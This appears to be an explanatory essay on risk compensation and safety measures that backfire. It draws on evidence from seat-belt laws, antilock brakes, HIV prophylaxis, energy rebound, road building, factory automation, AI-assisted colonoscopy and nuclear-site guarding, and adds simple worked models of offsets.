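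His result depends on how well the projection describes a United States without the rules. If it was a few per cent too low, he would have missed lives that the rules saved. The rise in motorcyclists' deaths is weak evidence that car drivers became more reckless, because the number of motorcycles more than doubled in those years.

In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) pointed out that several other researchers had found that belts and the federal standards substantially reduced occupant deaths. In *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, Graham and Garber (1984) wrote that many researchers still believed the standards had saved no lives. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found that the standards had saved many lives,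 with little or no offset.

Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Kahane started with the deaths that occurred and used the measured effectiveness of each technology to work out how many more people would have died in the same traffic without it. This method would not subtract deaths from any extra crashes that safer cars caused, so the estimate doesn't settle the argument with Peltzman.

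### Seat-belt laws

American states began requiring people to wear seat belts at different times, starting in December 1984, which gave researchers a much better test than a single national change would have. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997.

Researchers looked separately at people outside cars, such as pedestrians and cyclists. A seat belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if more pedestrians die when more drivers buckle up, drivers have probably become less careful.

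More people died, both inside and outside cars, where more people wore belts. This appears to support Peltzman, but people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so danger could be causing belt use instead of the other way round. Garbacz ran into this problem in the 1990s. He had found almost no compensation in 1985, but accepted the theory after finding that deaths rose with belt use. Cohen and Einav think he failed to allow for people's reasons for wearing belts.

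They avoided the problem by looking only at the changes in belt use that followed new laws. Belt use rose by about 22 percentage points where police could stop drivers for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 points where police could fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else. Each 10% increase in belt use cut deaths inside cars by about 1.3%.

Deaths outside cars did not clearly change with belt use, rising slightly in one version of the analysis and falling slightly in another. The rise, if real, would offset about 13% of the lives saved inside cars, or as much as about 40% within the margin of error. So the offset was probably small or nil, and it is very unlikely that belts caused more deaths than they prevented.

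Belts still saved fewer lives than the government expected. Officials estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, whereas Cohen and Einav's results imply 1,500 to 3,000. By the offset formula, between 46 and 73% of the expected gain did not materialise. Reckless driving is a poor explanation for most of the shortfall, because Cohen and Einav found no significant rise in the number of accidents in the 17 states where they could check. The law may instead have persuaded mainly cautious people to wear belts, and they were already less likely to crash.

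Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019 in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*. Laws that let police stop unbelted drivers cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%, and most versions of the analysis again showed no effect on people outside. But when they gave populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose in three of four versions after states moved from weaker to stronger enforcement.

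Anderson and colleagues found that the benefit of the stronger laws grew over time, from about 5% fewer deaths inside cars in the first year to almost 9% after four years or more. Drivers might take years to get used to feeling safer, so a short study could miss their reaction, but a delayed reaction should have made the benefit shrink over time.

### Antilock brakes

Drivers who bought antilock brakes and then drove faster helped inspire Tenner's book. He told Invention & Technology that these early buyers tended to be risk-takers.

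When a driver brakes hard on a slippery road, the wheels can lock and the car slides without responding to the steering. An antilock system releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second, so the wheels keep turning and the driver can still steer. The system worked extremely well on test tracks.

Tenner's observation complicates comparisons of crash rates. If risk-takers were more likely to buy antilock brakes, cars with them would crash more even if the brakes didn't change how anyone drove.

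A trial in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without antilock brakes. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the trial as a test of risk homeostasis and uses accident data from 1981 to 1983. The two groups had different types of crashes but about the same number overall. An earlier analysis had predicted that antilock brakes would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes in Germany, so by that standard nearly all of the expected benefit was offset.

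The researchers also studied the drivers' behaviour and identified six ways in which it offset the brakes' benefit, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes could do in some conditions. Random assignment makes this the best evidence that riskier driving can completely cancel a safety gain on the road. But taxi drivers spend all day in their cars and have a financial reason to hurry, so other drivers may not respond as strongly.

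*Fatal crashes of passenger vehicles before and after adding antilock braking systems*, an early American study by Farmer, Lund and colleagues, compared the last model year of each car without antilock brakes with the first year that had them as standard. The cars with antilock brakes were more likely to have crashes that killed their own occupants, especially crashes involving no other vehicle, and somewhat less likely to have crashes that killed people in other cars.

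With more data, the picture improved. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, examined American crashes from 1995 to 2007. For passenger cars, they found:

| Type of crash | Change with antilock brakes |
|---|---|
| All crashes | −6% |
| All fatal crashes | −1% (not significant) |
| Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | −13% |
| Fatal run-off-road crashes | +9% |
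| Fatal run-off-road crashes on wet, snowy or icy roads | +34% |

Antilock brakes reduced crashes but saved almost no lives. The benefit to pedestrians is the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts. The increase in cars running off the road could be a sign of faster driving, but Kahane and Dang found no convincing explanation for it.

Several researchers looked directly for changes in driving. On a closed track, drivers who had practised hard braking with antilock brakes went faster than those with ordinary brakes. To test this on real roads, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, filmed almost 10,000 number plates from bridges over Ohio highways and measured each vehicle's speed. They then identified the vehicles with antilock brakes, which were slightly faster on average at all four sites, but the differences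 were not statistically significant.

Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers were not compensating for antilock brakes. Their data cannot establish this, because they measured speed only in daylight on divided highways and not, for example, on wet bends. But they also had evidence that many drivers were barely aware of the brakes. In a telephone survey, 18% did not know whether their car had them. In another experiment, researchers pushed a foam car into the path of unsuspecting drivers, and on dry road 69% did not brake hard enough to lock the wheels or trigger the antilock system.

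In the early 1990s, fatal run-off-road crashes were 28% more common with antilock brakes than without them. Misuse probably explains some of these crashes. Some drivers took their foot off the brake pedal when they felt it vibrate, which is a mistake but not risk compensation. After a public campaign told drivers to keep pressing the pedal, the difference fell to 9%.

Electronic stability control later removed most of the problem. It brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding, and an early evaluation cited by Kahane and Dang found that it cut fatal run-off-road crashes in cars by 36%. If drivers always returned to the same level of risk, they should have offset this gain too.

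### Racing drivers

A little more speed can win a motor race, so drivers have a strong reason to use any extra protection to go faster. In 2001, NASCAR, the American stock-car racing organisation, made head-and-neck restraints compulsory. These tether the helmet so that the driver's head can't snap forward in a crash.

Adam Pope and Robert Tollison studied the result in 2010 and found, as quoted by Econlib, that the device "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury" but increased the number of accidents per race. Drivers apparently took more risks, but this offset only a very small part of the reduction in serious injuries, because the restraint made each crash so much less dangerous. The extra crashes do not amount to a reversal, because the restraint was not meant to prevent crashes.

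### Vaccines and HIV drugs

Some parents and politicians feared that vaccinating girls against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer, would encourage them to have more or riskier sex. In 2016 Monica Kasting and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of this question. None of the studies that measured sexual behaviour or infections found that vaccinated people took more risks.

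Most studies of whether the HPV vaccine encourages riskier sex compare people who chose the vaccine with people who did not. If cautious families are more likely to choose it, their caution could hide a small effect. Leah Smith and colleagues avoided this problem in 2015 by studying about 260,000 girls in Ontario, where eligibility for free vaccination depended on year of birth. Girls born just in time to qualify were no more likely to become pregnant or catch a sexually transmitted infection than those born just too early.

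Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a drug people take to avoid catching HIV, seems to change behaviour. In 2018 Michael Traeger and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of men who have sex with men. Most found that men had more sex without condoms after starting PrEP. The odds of a rectal chlamydia infection rose by 59%, though frequent check-ups may have detected infections that men would otherwise have missed.

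Riskier behaviour seems to have offset little of PrEP's protection against HIV itself. In PROUD, an English trial, 544 men were randomly assigned to start PrEP immediately or after a year. They knew which group they were in, so those taking the drug could change their behaviour in response. There were 20 new HIV infections among the men who had to wait and three among those who started at once, a reduction of 86% after allowing for how long researchers followed each man. Even if the drug would have prevented every infection when taken perfectly, only about 14% of its protection was lost, and missed pills could explain some of that. With so few infections, the true figure could be higher or lower.

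The extra chlamydia infections are a side effect in Tenner's sense, because PrEP was never meant to prevent them. A health service trying to reduce all sexually transmitted infections would have more reason to call them a revenge effect.

### When a safety gain reverses

None of these results shows a clear increase in deaths or serious injuries. The economist Philip Trammell has shown with a simple model that people can rationally respond to a safety improvement by taking so much more risk that they end up in more danger. People often assume that such a response would be irrational. Trammell had AI companies in mind, but the mathematics applies to anything people can use more aggressively as it becomes safer.

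Suppose an operator has a machine and chooses how much power, *C*, to use. Other people have already done an amount of safety work, *S*. The operator's chance of surviving is

survival = exp(−*C*/*S*)

where exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.72, raised to the power *x*. With no power there is no danger, so survival is 1. More power reduces survival and more safety work raises it. An operator who survives gets a benefit of *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without using the machine at all. An operator who doesn't survive gets zero. The expected benefit is therefore

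exp(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

To find the best choice of power, differentiate with respect to *C*:

exp(−*C*/*S*) × [1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S*]

This is zero when *C* + *k* = *S*, so the best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, provided *S* is greater than *k*. If *S* is lower, the machine is too dangerous to be worth using and the best choice is zero. Putting *C* = *S* − *k* back into the first formula gives

survival = exp(*k*/*S* − 1)

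If *k* is positive, this falls as *S* rises. The table shows the results for *k* = 1, first with no limit on power and then with a maximum of 4.

| Safety work | Power chosen, no limit | Survival, no limit | Power chosen, maximum of 4 | Survival, maximum of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.45 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 39 | 0.38 | 4 | 0.90 |

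Increasing safety work from 2 to 5 units would raise survival from 0.61 to 0.82 if the operator kept power at 1. Instead, the operator raises power to 4 and survival falls to 0.45, so the extra power offsets about 174% of the expected gain.

The operator's expected benefit rises from 1.2 to 2.2 because the extra power is worth the extra danger, so this isn't a mistake on the operator's part. Henderson makes a similar point about Peltzman's drivers, who save time by driving faster. But their speed also endangers pedestrians, who don't save any time.

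### Why the value of life without the machine matters

The operator keeps adding power until the percentage gain in benefit from a little more equals the percentage fall in survival. Doubling safety work, *S*, halves the fall in survival from each addition, so the operator can double the total benefit, *C* + *k*, before the gain and the fall are equal again. Because *k* is fixed, the whole increase must come from power, *C*. With *k* = 1, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 raises *C* from 1 to 3. Power triples while safety work doubles, so the operator is in more danger than before.

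If *k* is zero, life without the machine is no better than the disaster. The best choice is then *C* = *S*, and survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. The offset is exactly 100%, as in Wilde's theory, although this operator has no target level of risk.

If *k* is negative, doing without the machine is worse than the disaster, so the operator takes large risks from the start. More safety work then improves survival, though greater risk-taking offsets part of the gain. With *k* = −1, for example, raising *S* from 2 to 5 raises survival from 0.22 to 0.30. In most real cases *k* is positive, because people would rather go without a machine than be killed by it. Safety work is then most likely to backfire for people who have been holding back out of fear.

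### Limits on power

The reversal also depends on the operator having something to gain from more power. Once the operator in the table reaches the maximum power of 4, further safety work only improves survival. In reality the change would be more gradual, since people near the limit would still react a little to added safety.

This may explain why the evidence varies so much. Racing drivers can almost always gain from going faster. Traffic and speed limits already slow someone driving to work, and a seat belt doesn't make the journey quicker. A girl deciding whether to have sex may not be thinking about cervical cancer, in which case a vaccine against it doesn't remove a reason to abstain.

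The type of safety work matters too. In Trammell's formula, doubling safety work, *S*, lets the operator use twice the power at the same risk. Some safety improvements don't have this effect. An airbag that saves people at 30 miles an hour but not at 100 makes slow driving safer without making fast driving more attractive, and it could even give drivers a reason to slow down.

### Misjudging the danger

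In the model, a reversal can happen even though the operator understands the danger perfectly. Popular accounts often attribute risk compensation to people overestimating how much a device protects them, and such mistakes can make things worse. Suppose the operator always believes there is twice as much safety work as there really is. With *k* = 1 and *S* = 2, the operator chooses a power of 3 instead of 1, and survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. If *S* then rises to 5, survival falls further, to 0.17.

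People who don't notice a safety improvement can't respond to it by taking more risks, so they get its full benefit. This is one reason to expect drivers who don't know they have antilock brakes to compensate less than Munich taxi drivers who do know. Advertising a safety feature can therefore reduce its benefit, although drivers who know nothing about antilock brakes may use them badly.

### From the Wright brothers to airliners

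Trammell's best illustration is aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and very few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements made flying worth the risk, so more people flew and more died. Later improvements made each flight far safer, and by then flying recklessly offered little beyond a slightly cheaper ticket or a few minutes saved.

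He makes a similar argument about heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol partly because its dangers put most people off. If someone made it as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol and eventually kill more people.

In both examples, total deaths can rise because more people take part, even while each flight or dose becomes safer. The same thing happens when a levee makes each house safer but attracts more houses. Safer aircraft led to more crashes than there would have been if people had stayed on the ground, but the purpose of an aircraft is to take people somewhere, so deaths per flight are a better measure of whether aviation safety worked. By that measure, it worked extremely well.

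## Labour-saving devices that add work: repeating and recomplicating effects

A washing machine can lead a family to wash its clothes more often, which Tenner calls a repeating effect. The machine can also have a recomplicating effect by adding new chores, such as sorting fabrics by temperature or waiting at home for a repair.

The total time a household spends on a task is the number of times it does the task multiplied by how long the task takes each time. A repeating effect makes the household do the task more often, and a recomplicating effect makes the task take longer each time. The table shows both, with invented figures for a family whose weekly wash took six hours by hand.

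| | Washes a week | Hours per wash | Total hours | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | 6 | 6 | |
| Machine, same habits | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Machine, washing twice as often | 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Machine, with an hour of new chores per wash | 1 | 3 | 3 | 25% |
| Machine, with both changes | 2 | 3 | 6 | 100% |

The two effects multiply, so together they add more work than the sum of what each would add alone. But the family in the last row has twice as many clean clothes for the same six hours of work. Whether the machine failed therefore depends on whether they bought it to have more free time or more clean clothes.

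### Housework since the 1920s

The sociologist Joann Vanek made the best-known case for a repeating effect in "Time Spent in Housework" (*Scientific American*, 1974), which compared time diaries that American women had kept since the 1920s. Full-time housewives spent about 52 hours a week on housework in 1924 and 55 in 1966, although by then most had running water, a vacuum cleaner and a washing machine. Women with jobs did less housework than their mothers and grandmothers had done.

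In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan offered reasons why labour-saving devices had not reduced the housewife's work. Standards rose, so people who had once worn a shirt for several days expected a clean one every morning. Many inventions also saved other people's labour rather than the housewife's. Stoves that needed less fuel, for example, spared the men and boys who chopped the wood. Families that had sent their laundry out bought washing machines and did it at home. When shops stopped delivering, the housewife drove to them. Cowan calculated that a housewife in 1950 could achieve alone the level of health and cleanliness that had required a staff of three or four in a middle-class household in 1850.

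The economist Valerie Ramey later estimated the hours spent on housework back to 1900, and NBER's *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century* summarises her results. In 1900, servants added about ten hours a week to the housework done in middle- and upper-income homes. Appliances may have replaced those hours rather than the housewife's own. Poor families, who had no servants, lived in a few rooms, ate bakery bread and sausages, and wore dirty clothes. For them, a washing machine could be a great improvement even if it saved no time.

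Vanek's claim has not held up well for women in general. She worked from published tables, whereas Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, went back to the original diaries of rural women, many of them recovered from the US National Archives, and concluded that she was wrong. Ramey found that women of working age did about six hours a week less in 1965 than in 1900, and about twelve hours less in 2005 than in 1965. University of Michigan's *U.S. husbands are doing more housework while wives are doing less* also reports a sharp fall since 1965, to about 27 hours a week. Ramey's overall total barely changed because men took on more. Men without jobs, for example, did 11.9 hours a week in 1900 and 21.2 in 2005.

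Machines didn't necessarily cause the fall. In the 1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, full-time housewives still spent 50 to 60 hours a week on housework, and wives with full-time jobs spent about 35. If full-time housewives averaged 55 hours, the average for all wives would be 50 hours when one in four had a full-time job and 40 when three in four did. The average can therefore fall by ten hours even if the hours within each group stay the same. Vanek could be right about full-time housewives even though women as a whole were doing less housework. Appliances may still have helped by making it possible to run a home in 35 hours a week while holding a job.

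The direct test is to compare homes that own an appliance with homes that don't. *Appliances and their impact*, by Michael Bittman, James Rice and Judy Wajcman, points out that neither side of the dispute had data on appliance ownership. The paper used an Australian survey that did, and found that appliances rarely reduced the time women spent on housework. That fits a repeating effect, but families with the most laundry are also the most likely to buy a dryer, which could hide the time it saves them. The safest reading is that higher standards and the loss of servants used up much of the time that machines could have saved before the 1960s. There is little sign of a reversal, in which women would have done less housework without the machines.

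### Jevons and the energy rebound

Fuel is easier to measure than housework, so economists know more about repeating effects in energy. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons responded to a widespread hope that better engines and furnaces would make Britain's coal last longer. He argued that "the very contrary is the truth", because efficiency makes coal cheaper to use and people find more uses for it.

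Jevons's best figures came from Scottish ironworks. Between 1830 and 1863, they cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Whether the better furnaces increased coal use depends on how much iron Scotland would have made with the old ones. If output would have grown twentyfold anyway, coal use would have too, and the new furnaces halved it. If output would only have doubled, they raised coal use fivefold. The new furnaces also made it practical to smelt local ores that had been hard to use, so Jevons may well have been right about Scottish iron, though that doesn't show he was right about every engine.

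Economists now call the lost saving the rebound effect, and they measure it in the same way as the offset. Take a car that burns 1,000 litres of fuel a year. Its owner replaces it with one that uses 20% less per kilometre and expects to save 200 litres. But driving is now cheaper, so the owner drives 5% farther and burns 840 litres. The actual saving is 160 litres and the offset is 20%. In general, if fuel use per kilometre falls by a fraction *e* and distance rises by a fraction *d*,

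offset = *d* × (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

The offset reaches 100% when the owner drives 25% farther.

This is only the direct rebound. The owner also spends the fuel savings on other things, which take energy to make. If that energy equals 16 litres of fuel, the saving shrinks to 144 litres and the offset rises to 28%. Across a whole economy, lower demand for fuel also lowers its price for everyone else, and industries that use a lot of energy grow because their products become cheaper.

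Direct rebounds are usually modest. In 2009 Steve Sorrell and colleagues reviewed studies of driving, heating and cooling in rich countries and concluded that the long-run average was probably below 30%. Households in poorer countries may react more strongly because they have more unmet needs. In Mexico, Lucas Davis, Alan Fuchs and Paul Gertler studied a government scheme that helped people replace old refrigerators and air conditioners. The new refrigerators saved only about a quarter of the electricity that planners had predicted, and people who replaced their air conditioners used more electricity than before. The air conditioner result is a reversal, at least if the purpose was to save power. Much of the shortfall in refrigerator savings probably came from optimistic forecasts and from larger models with more features, so it shouldn't all be counted as a reaction to lower running costs.

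Estimates for whole economies are much higher. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies in 2021 and concluded that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings. In 2022, Anne Berner and colleagues estimated rebound at 78 to 101% after two years in the United States and four large European countries.

Offsets above 100%, where greater efficiency raises total energy use, are rare in studies of a single household use but not in models of whole economies. Sorrell reviewed eight such models for the UK Energy Research Centre in 2007, and about half predicted this result. Those models mostly simulated improvements in industry, which was also Jevons's subject. They are much less reliable than the household studies because nobody can observe the same economy without the improvement. Their results depend heavily on how easily the modellers assume firms can substitute energy for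 labour and machinery.

A large rebound can also be beneficial. A pensioner who insulates a freezing flat and then turns up the heating may save no gas, but is warm for the first time in years. A government that also wants to cut gas use can raise the price of gas. In the car example, a 25% rise in the price of fuel would restore the original cost per kilometre and remove the reason to drive farther.

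New roads fill up for much the same reason, which makes them Tenner's standard case of a recongesting effect. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) compared interstate highways and traffic in 228 American metropolitan areas between 1983 and 2003. Governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow, so they isolated differences in road supply that dated from a 1947 highway plan, the railways of 1898 and the routes of early explorers, none of which were designed for modern traffic. A 10% increase in lanes led to about 10.3% more traffic (margin of error roughly 8 to 12.5%), so the offset is close to 100% if the purpose was to relieve congestion. Little of the extra traffic came from other roads. Lorries accounted for 19 to 29% of it, more driving by residents for 9 to 39%, and people moving to the city for 5 to 21%. Duranton and Turner also found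 no evidence that more buses reduced traffic, since other drivers replace anyone who leaves the road, and they concluded that charging for congestion was the main option left. The new lanes still carried 10% more journeys, which benefited the people and firms making them.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Recomplicating effects are harder to count because the extra work often differs in kind from the work saved. Tenner told Invention & Technology that some products reach an optimum, after which they are very hard to improve without making them harder to use. He thought some people might write worse with the newest version of their word processor than with the plain one they had before.

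*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about factories, power stations and cockpits, is the most influential account of a recomplicating effect. It describes an engineer who thinks human operators are unreliable and tries to design them out. The engineer automates whatever can be automated and leaves people with an arbitrary collection of tasks that were too difficult to automate. Usually the operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

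Taking over from an automated system requires skills that automation has allowed to fade. A practised operator moves a chemical process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an unpractised one overshoots, corrects too far and sets the process swinging. Years of watching a screen can turn a practised operator into an unpractised one. Because people take over only when something has gone wrong, they need to be better than average at that moment.

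Operators also need to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this. Classroom teaching cannot replace experience either, since people remember what they use and understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of operators who had once run plants by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

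Watching the machine is no easier. Experiments on attention had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep a proper watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. Engineers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but operators can do this without taking the numbers in. A good controller may even hide a fault by correcting for it until the fault becomes too large to correct. And if the designers installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, then checking its decisions as it makes them is what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task" for the operator.

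Suppose a plant has 100 faults a year, 95 easy and 5 hard. Operators mishandle 1% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which gives 1.45 accidents a year. The company then installs automation that handles every easy fault correctly.

| | Easy faults mishandled | Hard faults mishandled | Accidents a year | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual plant | 1% | 10% | 1.45 | |
| Automated, skills unchanged | 0% | 10% | 0.50 | 0% |
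| Automated, skills fade | 0% | 20% | 1.00 | 53% |
| Automated, skills fade badly | 0% | 29% | 1.45 | 100% |

In the second row, operators mishandle 10% of the faults that reach them, up from 1.45%, although their skill has not changed. They look worse because the machine now handles the easy faults, much as fires look worse when crews put out all the mild ones. Only the last two rows include a loss of skill, and that loss has to nearly triple the failure rate on hard faults before automation makes the plant less safe.

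Bainbridge's paper is an argument about how automation can go wrong, and it gives no failure rates. In one of the few experiments it cites, people performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. In another, people did better by hand when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complicated cockpit simulator. This suggests that automation that adds work to an easy job may still help with a harder one.

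Bainbridge suggests that operators could run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator, although a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. The machine should fail obviously, and should sometimes decide more slowly than it could, so that a person can follow. Where a fault develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers can't make that reliable and the possible damage is unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the plant. These measures cost money, and the best automated plants, which seem to need training least, may need the most expensive training, because an operator whose system fails every ten years gets none of the practice that comes from dealing with alarms all day.

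### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Medical research has recently tested whether people lose skill when a machine helps them. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, small growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video and draw a box around anything that looks like an adenoma. Pooled results from 20 randomised trials suggested that the software raises by 8.1 percentage points the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma.

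Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how often doctors found adenomas without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. Four Polish clinics introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial that used it on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found them in 22.4% of 648. The fall was 6 percentage points, though it could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5.

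With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is higher than 22.4% but lower than the 28.4% they found before they ever used it. Taken at face value, AI lowered detection by 3.1 points when it was expected to raise it by 8.1, an offset of about 138%. This would be a reversal even when doctors had the software's help. But the 3.1-point drop is not statistically significant, and it depends on the two periods being comparable.

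That comparison has a serious weakness, because the clinics were busier in the second period. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of the study's examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. But the group was also slightly younger, which would tend to lower detection. The fall remained after they adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come in and had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

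There are other reasons for caution. The fall was largest at the clinic with the highest starting rate, where some decline was likely by chance alone. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per patient, but there were so few that the study could have missed a sizeable change.

If the effect is real, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten their skills. They had been practising for 27 years on average, and in the second period they still did nearly half of their examinations unaided, far more practice than Bainbridge's short spell of manual control in each shift. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors come to rely on the software and are less focused without it, which could both develop and wear off within weeks.

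A Norwegian trial supports that reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The trial measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
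|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. Neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues explain that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a temporary effect would appear only in Poland. The Norwegian result is also consistent with a modest lasting loss. The software didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, which may mean that they paid it little attention and so had not come to depend on it.

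*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) observed a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, doctors' detection rates in the rooms without AI did not decline. This setting is closer to the Polish one because the doctors had AI available throughout, and the result is evidence against a general loss of skill. But the doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss.

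A letter about the Japanese results, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. That is possible, but distraction seems unlikely to make doctors miss half the cancers. The Japanese researchers matched the two groups on recorded characteristics instead of assigning patients to rooms at random, so patients who were more likely to have cancer may still have ended up in the rooms without AI.

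AI-assisted colonoscopy creates extra work, and this is better documented than any loss of skill among doctors. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), the software adds less than a minute to the examination, but doctors also remove 11 to 39% more growths that were never going to become cancer. Each removal carries a small risk to the patient, and the growth goes to a laboratory. Many of the additional adenomas are also tiny, and no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents cancer or saves lives.

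### When backup systems cause accidents

The usual way to protect against the failure of a person or machine is to add another one. If two guards each miss one intruder in ten, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this reasoning can fail badly. Officials and experts had called for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Sagan warned that extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce.

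Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists Sagan's three reasons why redundancy can backfire. The first is common-mode error, in which the added part introduces a weakness that can make the whole system fail. The second is shirking, in which each guard relies on the others to keep watch. The third is overcompensation, a form of risk compensation in which an organisation takes more risks because it feels safer.

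A safety device caused an accident at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966. Engineers had fitted metal plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel as a late safety measure, which added another part that could break. A piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The main danger with guards is that one of them is working for the thieves. Suppose a gang tries to rob a site once a century on average, and each guard independently has a 90% chance of stopping it. Suppose also that each guard has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of helping thieves get in, and that one such insider is enough.

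| Guards | Successful outside attacks per million years | Insider thefts per million years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 10 | 300 | 310 |
| 4 | 1 | 400 | 401 |
| 12 | Almost none | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Adding a second guard makes the site much safer, but adding a third makes it slightly less safe. With twelve guards the site is less safe than with one, though still far safer than with none. If guards shirk, even a second one can make the site less safe. When each of two guards is careless enough to miss 40% of intruders, both will miss 16%, while one alert guard would miss only 10%.

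Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation like this, or the table, can show that more protection could backfire under certain assumptions, but not how often real sites have reached that point. By these invented figures, the experts who wanted more guards after 2001 would have been right about a site with one guard and wrong about a site with two. To tell which case applies, managers of a real site would need to know how often guards betray the site, which is much harder to find out than how many guards they employ.

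## How often remedies make things worse

A model of extra guards can show that a remedy could backfire, but not how many real remedies do. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that opponents of reform had been claiming for two centuries that reforms would produce the opposite of their aims, and that this happens far less often than they say.

### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

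Hirschman identified three standard objections to reform. The perversity thesis is that a reform will worsen the problem it addresses, which is a reversal. The futility thesis is that the reform will change nothing, which is an offset of about 100%. The jeopardy thesis is that the reform may work but will endanger something else people value, such as liberty.

People often confuse these claims. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, points out that Peltzman found car safety rules futile, not perverse. Critics also call a measure futile when its effect is merely small. Sunstein imagines an anti-smoking measure that prevents 1,000 of the roughly 480,000 deaths that smoking causes in the United States each year. It barely changes the total, but if a life is worth $10 million, the measure is worth $10 billion a year. If officials expected it to save 1,000 lives, none of the expected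 benefit has been offset.

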